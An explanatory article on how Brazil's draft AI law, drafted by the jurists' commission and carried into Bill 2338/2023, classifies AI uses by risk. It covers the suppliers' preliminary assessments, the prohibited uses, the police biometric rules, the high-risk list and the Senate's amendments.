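# Risk classification in the AI law drafted by Brazil's commission of jurists under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva

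## What is the jurists' draft, and how does it decide a system's level of risk?

The jurists' draft is a proposed Brazilian law on artificial intelligence (AI). A commission of 18 legal experts wrote it in 2022 at the request of the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress. In May 2023 it became the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which Congress is still considering. The draft regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It prohibits a few uses, allows a longer list of others only with extra safeguards, and leaves the rest under lighter rules. The supplier classifies a system before it goes on the market or into service, and a public authority can later correct the classification.

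### How the commission worked

Three AI bills were already before Congress when the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up the jurists' commission on 17 February 2022 to draft one text that could replace them all. Senator Styvenson Valentim's 2019 bill contained principles for the use of AI, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's 2020 bill contained principles and guidelines, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's 2021 bill contained ethical guidelines. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member who presents the text.

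Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, describes in full how the commission worked. The members held twelve hearing panels in April and May 2022, with more than fifty speakers, and an international seminar in June. They also received 102 written contributions from public bodies, companies, academics and civil society. Most speakers who addressed the form of the law wanted concrete obligations, not just a statement of principles. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the research institute IP.rec, objected that Bismarck's bill contained no sanctions. A minority preferred a law of principles, or wanted Brazil to wait until other countries had legislated. In May the members split into five subgroups, and Bruno Bioni coordinated the one on risk categories and impact assessment.

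The commission approved the report unanimously on 1 December 2022. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim record of that meeting, Cueva recalled a fear that the group might do too little or too much. He thought it had now reached consensus on difficult matters, and that the text perhaps reflected the average opinion of its members. Five days later the commission delivered its report, which ran to more than 900 pages. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva then said he hoped the members had erred in neither direction. Both times he was speaking of the draft as a whole and did not single out the risk categories.

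It is unclear how far the unanimous vote reflected agreement among the members. Cueva said at the delivery that they had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones, and nobody spoke when he opened the report for discussion before the vote. Mendes mentioned one long debate, about whether the state needed its own chapter. In the two public meetings, the members revealed nothing about any disagreements they may have had over risk.

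### Rights for everyone, duties by risk

Mendes described three pillars of the draft: rights for people affected by AI systems, a grading of risk, and governance duties for those who supply or operate the systems. The rights do not depend on a system's risk grade. Anyone affected by a system has the right to know in advance that they are dealing with AI, to ask for an explanation of its output, and to receive fair treatment and privacy. They can contest an output or ask for human review only if the output has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests.

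The duties fall on two kinds of actor. A supplier (*fornecedor*) develops an AI system, or has one developed, to market it or use it in a service under its own name. An operator (*operador*) uses a system, except for personal and non-professional purposes. The draft calls suppliers and operators "AI agents", a term that here does not refer to autonomous software. Mendes explained that some foreign documents call the operator a "user". The commission avoided that word because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer.

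All AI agents must meet basic requirements on transparency, data management and information security. Beyond these requirements, the draft names two categories of risk. Excessive risk covers prohibited uses, such as social scoring by the state. High risk covers fourteen listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. These are lawful only with further safeguards, including testing, automatic logs, human oversight and an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented and repeated study of the system's dangers and benefits. Systems without a listed use fall into a lower, unnamed category, which presumably includes most everyday software.

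The draft's obvious model is the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act. *100 IA*, a practical guide to the Brazilian bill from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), counts four levels of risk in the European model and three in the Brazilian one. The extra European level covers systems such as chatbots, for which the main obligation is to tell people they are talking to a machine. The jurists could do without that level because the right to prior information in their draft applies to every system.

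In the memorandum accompanying the draft, the jurists insisted that it was not, and should not be, "a legal transplant" of foreign rules. They pointed to Brazil's own inequalities, above all structural racism. Their definitions of direct and indirect discrimination come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil adopted in 2022 with the rank of a constitutional amendment. The jurists' claim is fair for the chapter on rights but less convincing for the risk tiers, because the short set of prohibitions, the list of high-risk purposes and the first classification by the supplier all have close European counterparts. Mendes called grading by risk a feature of every AI regulation then under way, and officials of the European Commission spoke at the June seminar.

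### Article 13: the preliminary assessment

Article 13 requires a company that builds an AI system, such as software to screen job applicants, to carry out a preliminary assessment and classify the system's risk before marketing it or using it in a service. This applies to every AI system, however harmless it seems. The draft's broad definition of AI covers systems based on logic and knowledge representation as well as machine learning, provided that they infer how to reach a set of objectives and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. At the hearings, Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation Febraban had warned that a broad definition would create uncertainty about computer systems that banks have used for years and that nobody thinks of as AI.

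Only the supplier has to make the preliminary assessment. An employer who buys the screening software is an operator and does not have to repeat it. Because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the supplier must classify its product as high-risk. The competent authority, a federal body that the executive would name, then receives both the preliminary assessment and the algorithmic impact assessment.

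A supplier that concludes its product is not high-risk must still document the assessment and keep a record, so that others can hold the supplier to account later. A private company does not have to send that record to anyone, but public bodies must publish the preliminary assessments of the systems they develop or use, whatever the level of risk.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify. A language model can draft a letter or mark an exam, so it has no single use to compare with a list. Its supplier must include in the assessment the purposes or applications indicated for the model, with reference to the high-risk list. This leaves a gap, because article 13 does not require operators to make a new assessment when they use the model for a high-risk purpose that the supplier never indicated. Another provision helps a little, since an AI agent who learns of an unexpected risk to people's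 rights after a system's release must immediately inform the authority and the people affected.

The authority can overrule the supplier's assessment after giving notice. It may also order an algorithmic impact assessment to help with its investigation, before it has decided that the system is high-risk. If it reclassifies the system as high-risk, the impact assessment and all the other high-risk measures become compulsory. The supplier may also be penalised if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Because this includes incomplete assessments, a careless supplier can be penalised as well as a dishonest one. Article 13 sets no deadline for reclassification and does not mention a right of reply, although the supplier would have one in any proceedings that led to a sanction.

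Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), keeps the jurists' procedure. Its article 13 differs from article 13 of the draft only in small points of grammar, and its definitions and chapter on rights differ only in minor changes of wording.

### What turns on the result

The classification affects who has to prove what when a system causes harm. Under article 27 of the draft, a supplier or operator who causes damage must repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. If the system is of high or excessive risk, the supplier or operator is strictly liable in proportion to its part in the damage, so the victim need not prove fault. For any other system, the draft presumes fault, and the supplier or operator must disprove it. In both cases, a supplier or operator escapes liability by proving that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit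 from it, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event.

The gap between the two regimes is therefore moderate. Even at the lowest level of risk, the victim starts with an advantage, and a lower classification only gives the supplier the chance to show that it took proper care. The supplier does not get that chance in consumer cases, where Mendes stressed that the strict and joint liability of Brazil's Consumer Defence Code would continue to apply. The classification matters most for people who have no consumer relationship with the supplier or operator, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening program.

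Administrative sanctions apply to breaches at every risk level. The authority may issue a warning, publicise the infraction, suspend the system, forbid the use of certain databases or exclude the offender from regulatory test schemes for up to five years. It may also impose a fine of up to R$50 million per infraction. For a private company, the fine also may not exceed 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil in the previous year, which is the lower of the two limits when that turnover is below R$2.5 billion. The authority must consider good faith, cooperation and the company's internal precautions when it sets the penalty. If the system is prohibited, the authority must at least impose a fine and, if the offender is a company, suspend its activities in part or in full.

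### Can suppliers classify themselves?

Mendes called self-classification quite simple, because the supplier need only check whether its system is on the high-risk list. According to the Senado Federal transcript, the commission intended the list to be exhaustive so that companies could be certain what counted as high-risk. She is surely right about many products. Credit scoring, for example, is named on the list. Other entries require judgement. Autonomous vehicles are on the list only where their use may endanger people's physical integrity, and the entry on access to services depends on which services count as essential. Article 13 also refers suppliers to "the criteria" of the whole chapter, which could mean the list alone, as Mendes's account suggests, or could include the broader criteria that the authority must use when it updates the list.

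Suppliers also have a reason to prefer a low result, because they classify their own systems and a high-risk classification brings an impact assessment, extra documentation and strict liability. The jurists tried to counter this with the compulsory record, backed by reclassification and penalties, which should deter suppliers from recording something they know to be false. These measures are less likely to catch doubtful cases that nobody examines, because the authority receives assessments only of systems that suppliers have declared high-risk. It would have to learn about the others from complaints, reports of serious incidents or its own inquiries.

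Companies worry more about the authority than about the supplier. The Senate committee on AI held a hearing on risk categories and the preliminary assessment on 1 July 2024 (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião*, 2024). In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, her slides for a Senate hearing, the lawyer Patricia Peck argued that investment in AI is long-term and that possible reclassification makes it less secure. A company might design and price a product for one set of duties, then face different ones years later.

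The concern is reasonable, but reclassification is also the main check on the supplier's classification of its own system. Procedural safeguards can meet part of the objection. The committee's wording as of 2 December 2024, reproduced in Senator Mecias de Jesus's amendment of that date, *Emenda*, guaranteed the company a hearing and a full defence before reclassification and required the authority to give reasons for ordering an impact assessment. Article 13 of the jurists' draft contains neither safeguard.

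### From duty to good practice

By then the committee had made a larger change, turning the preliminary assessment from a legal obligation into a good practice. The change came in *Complementação de Voto*, an opinion on a new round of amendments that the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented on 27 November 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Gomes rejected an amendment, also from Jesus, that would have deleted the assessment altogether, because he considered the procedure important for sorting systems by risk. He made the assessment a good practice when he partly accepted an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that was mainly about health care.

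Gomes presented the new version as friendlier to innovation, with more control after a system's release and much less before it. He also distanced it from what he called the precautionary European approach, which critics had found disproportionate and static. These reasons explain the direction of the change, but not how a procedure can be too important to delete yet optional for companies.

Under article 12 of the Senate text, which the full Senate passed on 10 December 2024, an AI agent "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before a system enters the market or comes into use. The assessment counts as good practice, can earn the agent benefits under the rules on sanctions, and may bring priority treatment in conformity assessments. Sectoral regulators decide when a simplified assessment is enough and when the agent needs none. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies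 by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than fifty civil-society organisations, quotes the article's wording.

The coalition wants the duty restored, arguing that agents need the assessment to know which obligations they have. It answers the objection about innovation by pointing out that the Senate text already exempts research, testing and development before a system's release, so a compulsory assessment at release would not hinder that work. Its alternative wording would require every AI agent to make the assessment but let regulators simplify or waive it for small firms and startups. The coalition's argument is strong, but its drafting needs another look because the proposed article would make the assessment compulsory and still describe it as a good practice.

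Jesus objected from the opposite side. He wanted the article to include the word "voluntary" and pointed to a contradiction with article 25, which required developers of high-risk systems to submit their preliminary assessment with the impact assessment. He suggested that the law could not demand a copy of the preliminary assessment if it was optional. He also saw no sense in letting regulators waive an assessment that nobody had to do. The Senate did not adopt his changes to article 12, since the wording that the coalition quotes lacks the word "voluntary" and keeps the waiver. His criticism of the drafting seems right, whether the assessment should be voluntary or mandatory.

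Brasil de Fato reported in late 2024 that industry, including the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta, was also resisting the bill. Slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, contain a complaint that the high-risk cases and the classification of applications lack clarity and legal certainty. Making the assessment optional does little to resolve that uncertainty, and a company that skips it will have no record of its reasoning to show the authority later. The change also weakens the jurists' safeguard against self-interest, because a supplier that skips the assessment can't be found to have made a false one.

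### The bill in Congress

The Senate passed its text by a symbolic vote, without a count, and Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* named three senators who spoke against it. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal record. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any amendments by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia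 fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) noted. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No report of a vote had appeared by early December 2026.

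## Which uses does the draft prohibit?

Article 14 of the jurists' draft prohibits the use of AI for subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by the state. Article 15 conditionally bans the police from using remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as the face. In the memorandum that opens the Senado Federal's final report, the jurists wrote that the uses in article 14 put non-negotiable rights at risk. Many contributors had warned them in writing that biometric identification was also highly dangerous, but the jurists left open the possibility that a future federal law would allow it.

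### Manipulation and vulnerable groups

The draft bans any system that uses subliminal techniques with the aim or effect of inducing a person to behave in a way that is harmful or dangerous to their own health or safety, or that goes against "the foundations of this Law". Because the effect alone is enough, a supplier cannot defend itself by showing that it meant no harm. The draft does not define "subliminal", but the word presumably excludes persuasion that people can notice, such as a countdown timer on a shopping site.

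The draft bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group, such as those linked to age or disability, "so as to induce" its members to behave in a way that harms their health or safety or goes against the law's foundations. The system doesn't have to use a hidden technique. A chatbot built to urge teenagers with eating disorders to skip meals would be a clear case. It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot that does this without anyone having planned it, since the article does not repeat the words "aim or effect" here.

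The reference to foundations widens both bans considerably. Article 2 lists ten foundations, including human rights, equality, privacy and consumer protection. A system that used subliminal cues to make people hand over intimate data could therefore break the law without endangering anyone's health. But the list also includes innovation and free competition, and it is unclear what acting against those would mean for a manipulated person.

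According to the Senado Federal transcript, Mendes likened the banned practices to ones the Consumer Defence Code already forbids, and doubted that the bans were much of an innovation. Article 37 of the Code treats advertising as abusive if it exploits children's lack of judgement or could induce consumers to behave in a way harmful or dangerous to their health or safety. The draft applies almost the same words to all kinds of AI systems and protects people who are not consumers, such as employees. The foundations clause goes further than that wording, and Mendes left it out when she summarised the bans.

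### Social scoring by the state

The scoring ban has more conditions. It applies only when a public body evaluates, classifies or ranks people by their social behaviour or personality, using a universal score that affects access to goods, services or public policies. The scoring must also be "illegitimate or disproportionate". A city that restricted residents' access to housing and transport because of a general score built from their social media posts would probably meet every condition. A benefits office that uses software to check an applicant's income would not, because it assesses one matter for one purpose. Its software would count as high-risk instead.

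The words "illegitimate or disproportionate" imply that a state could lawfully run a universal social score if it had a good enough reason. This is hard to reconcile with the jurists' claim that non-negotiable rights are at stake. The qualifier might be useful if the ban otherwise covered harmless schemes, but most of those are already excluded because the ban applies only to universal scores.

The ban does not cover private scoring. If landlords and shops shared a score of people's social behaviour, a low score could harm a person as much as one under a state scheme. Only the draft's other rules, such as those on discrimination and access to essential services, would apply to such a score.

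### Are the bans too vague?

In her Senate slides, Peck said that the wording of the prohibitions in a later version was very open and created uncertainty. That version banned inducing behaviour that caused or was likely to cause harm to health, safety or other fundamental rights. She also saw a problem with listing banned systems at all, because so much depends on how and where people use them. Her objection to the wording applies at least as strongly to the jurists' draft, because "against the foundations of this Law" is vaguer than harm to a fundamental right.

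The jurists' best reply is the parallel with consumer law, where Brazilian courts have long had to interpret similar words about health and safety. Article 16 of the draft also requires the competent authority to regulate excessive-risk systems after public consultation and hearings. The authority could use that power to define "subliminal" or to give examples of exploitation. These answers deal reasonably well with the core of the bans, but not with the foundations clause. The bans would also take effect with the rest of the law, a year after publication, even if the authority had not issued any regulations.

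Vague wording is a bigger problem in the prohibitions than elsewhere in the draft because the authority cannot go below the minimum penalty in article 36, a fine plus suspension for legal entities. This minimum applies to developing and supplying a prohibited system as well as using it, although article 14 prohibits only implementation and use. The suspension rule also suits companies better than the state. Only public bodies can break the scoring ban, and it is hard to imagine the authority suspending a ministry's activities.

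### Article 15: a camera in a metro station

Suppose the police want to use a live facial recognition camera in a metro station to compare every passenger's face with photographs of wanted people. Article 15 would apply because the police would be identifying people remotely and continuously, for public security, in a space open to the public. If the metro company used the same camera only to open ticket gates, article 15 would not apply, but the system would still be high-risk.

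Under article 15, the police may not use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces until Congress passes a specific federal law allowing it. Neither a city decree nor the AI law itself is enough, because the article requires a separate federal statute. That statute must limit the police to proportionate and strictly necessary measures, and provide for due process, judicial control and protection against discrimination.

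The police also need a court order connected with an individual criminal prosecution. A judge could authorise a search for a named robbery suspect, but probably not an ongoing search for every fugitive in the city. The search must fall within one of three cases: prosecuting a crime with a maximum prison sentence above two years, looking for crime victims or missing people, or responding to a crime in progress. The two-year threshold is low enough to include even simple theft.

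Two of these cases are hard to reconcile with the requirement of a court order and a prosecution. A family looking for a grandfather with dementia may have no crime to report, and officers chasing a thief through a station cannot wait for a judge. The separate federal law would have to resolve both problems.

If the camera finds a match, the responsible official must review it before anyone acts against the passenger. Under Article 21, the public body must also issue rules on safeguards before it uses any biometric system, and it may not process data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. That restriction protects passengers from racial profiling, but it could make it harder to check whether the camera misidentifies Black passengers more often than others.

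Even a camera that met all these conditions could break article 12, which prohibits systems that may lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination, whatever their level of risk. A system can break the article by affecting one group disproportionately, even if its criteria look neutral. Article 12 still allows different treatment for demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate reasons. Because it is in the chapter on rights rather than the section on excessive risk, the minimum penalty does not apply automatically.

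### How the Senate changed the biometric rules

The Senate text moved the biometric ban into article 13, its list of prohibited uses, and rewrote the exceptions. Coalizão Direitos na Rede quotes the new article in full. The table compares that article with the jurists' version and with article 5 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| | Jurists' draft | Senate text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
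| Uses covered | Continuous use for public security | Any real-time use in publicly accessible spaces | Real-time use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces |
| Separate law | Specific federal law | Not required | National law |
| Authorisation | Court order | Prior court order for investigations and prosecutions; immediate notice to a judge for crimes in progress | Court or independent authority; in urgent cases, police may start first and apply within 24 hours |
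| Crimes under investigation | Maximum sentence above two years | All except minor offences | Listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Crimes in progress | Yes | Only if the prison sentence exceeds two years | No separate exception |
| Missing people and victims | Yes | Yes, and also grave, imminent threats to life or physical integrity | Missing people and victims of certain crimes; also imminent threats to life and terrorist threats |
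| Fugitives and arrest warrants | No separate exception | Yes | Only for the listed serious crimes |

The Senate text is stricter in some respects. In an ordinary investigation, the police must have reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain the proof. The exclusion of minor offences changes little, because Brazilian law generally defines these as offences with a maximum sentence of two years or less.

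The exception for fugitives and warrants matters much more, because it would let the police check images from the metro camera against a list of people with outstanding arrest warrants, without a separate federal law or an order for each search. Any of those people might pass through the station at any time, so the police would have a reason to run the checks all day.

The Senate text is also less clear about private cameras. Its ban covers publicly accessible spaces in general, but the exceptions concern only public security and the courts, so Peck asked what would happen to biometric systems in shopping centres, banks, schools and stadiums. Read literally, the text prohibits a shop's live facial recognition but allows some police use. The jurists' version avoids this problem because its article 15 applies only to public security.

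### Should the police have exceptions at all?

In a letter to the Senate rapporteur in May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allied groups asked for a ban without exceptions. They objected that an early Senate version had dropped the requirement of a federal law and widened the permitted cases. They mainly argued that a live camera has to scan everyone in view to find one person, so no exception protects the others. They also cited studies that found more errors for Black people, especially Black women, and cases where police stopped innocent people. In Bahia, officers violently approached a mother and her son. In Sergipe, they escorted a football fan out of a packed stadium, and the authorities later discontinued the system.

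The coalition's later briefing for deputies adds the case of an elderly man whom São Paulo's system misidentified as a fugitive rapist in 2025. These cases show that errors can do serious harm, but the coalition does not give the figures for scans, matches and wrongful stops needed to calculate an error rate.

São Paulo's municipal programme, Smart Sampa, shows how far the technology has spread. Its contract is worth R$588 million, according to *Falhas no Smart Sampa expõem Sentinelx e contrato de R$ 588 milhões* (Machado da Costa, 2026). *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial* (Farias, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the city launched a helicopter with a camera for facial recognition at a distance of 40 km. The programme's accuracy is harder to judge. The opinion column *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026) called the system a "black box" and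 said that nobody knows whether it reproduces racist policing.

In October 2026 the news site UOL revealed that a security failure in Smart Sampa had exposed 181 users' logins and passwords and the records of more than 6,000 security agents. The National Human Rights Council then asked for the programme's suspension (Crobelatti, *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*, 2026). Restricted data had been online for about 11 months, and the police opened an inquiry (Jornal de Brasília, *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa*, 2026). Court orders can limit whom the police look for, but they cannot prevent the theft of passwords, which is a separate danger from mistaken identity.

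The city still supports the programme. Mayor Ricardo Nunes defended it after the leak, and his administration blamed a single municipal guard (Wentz, 2026, *Nunes defende Smart Sampa após vazamento e culpa agente da GCM*). The city also publicises arrests of fugitives. These arrests are the best practical argument for exceptions to a ban, because a judge has already ordered the arrest and the camera only helps to carry out the order. A total ban would also stop the police from using cameras to find a missing child.

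In the Senate, Jesus went further and proposed deleting the biometric ban. Gomes rejected the amendment because these systems produce false positives and false negatives that mainly affect marginalised groups. He also warned that human operators may trust an AI system's results too much. This warning also counts against his own text, whose exceptions rely on an official to review each match. The case for a ban is stronger for routine scanning for fugitives, which scans the most people and has no natural end. A short search under a court's control is easier to defend when a child is missing or there is an immediate threat to life.

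The coalition also complained that the Senate text leaves the permitted uses in a "normative limbo", without a risk level or governance rules. This is partly right. The jurists listed biometric identification as high-risk, while the only biometric systems on the Senate's high-risk list are those for recognising emotions. However, Gomes's committee version required public bodies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometric systems for identification.

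### Additions to the list and the European bans

The Senate text also prohibits three uses that article 14 of the jurists' draft does not mention: autonomous weapons, tools for producing child sexual abuse material, and systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict crime. The jurists had treated crime prediction as high-risk. Gomes's version defined autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It did not apply to AI used solely for national defence, so the weapons ban would mainly affect the police and other civilian users.

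The early Senate version allowed autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. In its 2024 letter, the coalition opposed this and argued that Brazil should regulate such weapons in a separate law. The Senate adopted a full ban but kept it in the AI bill.

The Senate text also changed the bans on manipulation. It no longer requires a subliminal technique, it protects third parties from harm, and it replaces the law's "foundations" with "other fundamental rights". This makes the harm easier to identify. But the text also places these bans under the words "with the purpose of", which can make them depend on intention. The coalition objected that intention is hard to prove and that a tool able to generate child abuse material would be lawful if its makers had not designed it for that purpose. Gomes's version of 27 November 2024 had avoided this by prohibiting such tools regardless of intention.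 The text the Senate passed two weeks later put them back under the purpose requirement.

CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, wants the list to cover sexual deepfakes of adults too. It cites a study in which women made up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes. Its proposal would prohibit systems intended to produce or spread nude or sexual images without the express consent of the people shown. The phrase "with the purpose of" limits this ban, so it might not cover a general image generator that users misuse.

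The EU AI Act shares the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring, but some differ in scope. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities and those acting for them, and the jurists' draft set a similar limit a year later. The final Act also bans private scoring, while the Senate text keeps the jurists' limit. The Senate text appears stricter on crime prediction, since the EU prohibits it only when the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

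The EU also prohibits the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. Neither Brazilian list contains these bans. Conversely, the EU Act as adopted has no specific ban on tools for producing child abuse material, and it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

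## Which uses count as high-risk, and who can change the list?

A use that the draft does not prohibit may still be high-risk. Article 17 lists fourteen purposes that make a system high-risk, and article 18 lets the competent authority add others. Pacheco's bill contains both articles.

### The fourteen purposes

One entry on the high-risk list covers safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks. Another covers systems that prioritize emergency calls or dispatch firefighters, ambulances and other emergency services.

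The entry on education includes software that decides admissions or assesses and monitors students. The entry on work includes software used to screen applicants, decide promotions and dismissals, allocate tasks and monitor performance. It also covers access to self-employment, so an app that assigns orders to freelance couriers would probably be high-risk.

Another entry covers decisions on who may receive, keep or lose an essential service, public or private, including welfare benefits. A separate entry covers credit ratings and assessments of how much debt a person can carry. It mentions only natural persons, so it does not cover software that rates companies.

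Health and autonomous vehicles also each have an entry. The remaining six mostly concern state power: the administration of justice, biometric identification, criminal investigation and public security, searches for patterns in large sets of crime data, investigations by administrative authorities, and migration and border control. The entry on criminal investigation includes estimates of how likely a person is to offend or reoffend.

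Article 17 classifies a system by what people use it for. An image-recognition model is high-risk when a doctor uses it to look for tumours, but not when a farmer uses it to look for pests. The jurists departed from this principle in the entry for "biometric identification systems", which names a technology and so covers a gym's fingerprint check on its members as well as a police camera.

Some entries are also broader than others. Autonomous vehicles are high-risk only when their use may endanger people's physical integrity. The health entry covers "applications in the area of health" without any such condition, and diagnosis and medical procedures are only examples.

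### A hospital scheduler and a chatbot in a bank

Suppose a hospital buys one program that marks possible tumours on scans and another that offers patients available appointment times. The first is plainly high-risk. Under a literal reading of the draft law, the second is too, because it is an application in the area of health. Its supplier could reasonably argue that booking is office work rather than health care if the program is a simple calendar, but not if it ranks patients by urgency, since a bad ranking can delay treatment.

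If a bank employee gives a general chatbot a customer's account statements and asks whether to approve a loan, the use is high-risk, because article 17 refers to systems "used for" the listed purposes. The same chatbot is not high-risk when a colleague uses it to draft letters. This is the right result, but there may be no record of it, because article 13 does not require the bank to reassess the chatbot.

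Gomes's version of 27 November 2024 closes part of this gap by treating a business that changes a system's purpose as its developer, with the developer's duties. But it is debatable whether a bank changes the purpose of a product that its maker sells for almost any purpose.

### Nine criteria, of which one is enough

Under article 18, the authority may add a use to the high-risk list if it meets at least one of nine criteria. Four concern the harm: the system may impair people's rights or their use of a service, it has a high potential for material, moral or discriminatory damage, its harm would be hard to reverse, or a similar system has already caused damage. Two concern the people affected: there may be very many of them, or they may belong to a vulnerable group. The last three cover systems that are too opaque to supervise easily, that use data from which individuals are easy to identify,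 or that use data people reasonably expect to stay confidential.

This requirement is easy to meet. A music app with millions of listeners meets the criterion of scale, and many products based on large neural networks would meet the one on opacity. The procedure limits the authority more. Before adding a use, the authority must consult the sector's regulator, if there is one, hold a public consultation and a public hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. It does not have to follow the advice it receives.

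The same nine criteria govern additions to the list of prohibited uses. Article 18 gives no guidance on when to ban a use and when to require extra safeguards instead, so as worded, the authority could ban a use merely because it is widespread. In Gomes's version, regulators may add uses only to the high-risk list. Coalizão Direitos na Rede still describes the Senate's list of prohibited uses as open to additions, but does not name a provision that allows them.

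### Is the list closed?

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Mendes told the commission that the high-risk list was not illustrative, and minutes later said that Brazil needed a central authority partly to update it.

The two statements are compatible if the list is closed at any given time but the authority can add to it. On this reading, the authority cannot treat a product as high-risk just because it resembles something on the list. It must first add the new purpose through the public procedure in article 18. Its power to reclassify individual products then serves to correct mistakes about purposes already on the list. If the authority could apply the nine criteria directly to a single product, it could avoid the consultations, and the list would give companies little certainty.

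Even on the better reading, a company can know only whether its product is high-risk now. Article 18 has no transition period for products already on sale when the authority adds a use to the list. Gomes's version requires one, and also requires regulators to consider the practical difficulties companies face.

In its March 2026 recommendations, CGI.br also asks for a reasonable time to adapt. It wants the list to remain illustrative, but would forbid automatic or indefinite extensions without express technical reasons. The coalition also wants an illustrative list, but with regulators making additions periodically and by criteria set out in the law, so its disagreement with Mendes is largely about whether to call the list illustrative.

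### What happened when ITS Rio applied the list

ITS Rio tested the list on 110 AI uses in Brazil. It collected them by asking different sectors, with help from the Brazilian AI association Abria, and by searching Brazilian periodicals. It then compared each use with Gomes's version of 7 June 2024, which had thirteen high-risk categories and already limited the health entry to diagnosis and procedures with a relevant risk to patients.

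ITS Rio judged 38 of the uses, or 35%, to be potentially high-risk. Seventeen were in health, five in education, four in the administration of justice, and three each in recruitment and administrative investigations. There were two each in access to essential services, the ranking of calls for such services, and biometrics. The institute gave no count of prohibited uses.

ITS Rio compared its 35% with 18% in a similar European study and 10% in a European Commission estimate, and concluded that the bill would impose an exceptional burden. The comparison does not support that conclusion because the samples differed. Health made up 42% of the Brazilian sample, whereas the largest areas in the European one were marketing and sales, customer service and human resources. A sample with so many medical products would contain many high-risk uses under almost any law. The institute itself warned that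 its sample did not reflect the distribution of the Brazilian market.

The sample had about 46 health uses, and fewer than half were potentially high-risk under the narrower health entry of June 2024. All of them could have counted under the jurists' wording, which might have raised the potentially high-risk share of the whole sample to around 60%.

Some uses were hard to classify even under the narrower wording. ITS Rio thought that aids to diagnosis or treatment could include both a program that calculates a cancer patient's radiation dose and one that helps doctors keep up with medical literature, although the first is obviously more dangerous. The condition of relevant risk should separate them if a regulator explains what "relevant" means. In education, the institute had trouble classifying software that personalises teaching or manages a school's paperwork.

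Two of its other complaints are weaker. It objected that the bill does not mention agriculture, which made up a quarter of the sample, but the omission only leaves farmers under the lighter rules. It also suggested that the categories do not reflect the market, because five of them, including autonomous vehicles and critical infrastructure, had no example in the sample. But a legislator may have good reason to regulate self-driving cars before they are common.

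### The objection that whole fields are high-risk

Senator Vanderlan Cardoso made industry's case in *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, arguing that treating every use of AI in health or education as high-risk would discourage cheap, safe products in the sectors that could gain most from them. He compared this to imposing the same duties on a hospital's scalpels, which are dangerous, and on the scissors it uses to cut labels, which are almost harmless. The federal audit court had also warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation, according to the Senado Federal agenda for the July 2024 hearing.

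Cardoso is right about the jurists' entry on health and largely right about education. But his comparison does not count against the list as a whole, because a scalpel and a pair of scissors differ in purpose, and most of the entries describe purposes. "Recruitment" and "credit rating", for example, are closer to purposes than to sectors.

His remedy also went too far, because it would have exempted any application that did not "exclusively" determine a decision. An employer could meet that test by having a manager approve every rejection the software suggested. Gomes accepted the amendment in part and wrote a narrower exception, which the Senate text keeps. It covers intermediary technology that does not influence or determine the outcome, and systems that perform a restricted procedural task. The exception would cover a program that converts CVs to a single format, but not one that ranks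 them.

Gomes rejected a related proposal by Jesus to exempt AI used in the courts whenever a human supervises it. He warned about excessive trust in AI, and that warning applies equally to Cardoso's use of the word "exclusively".

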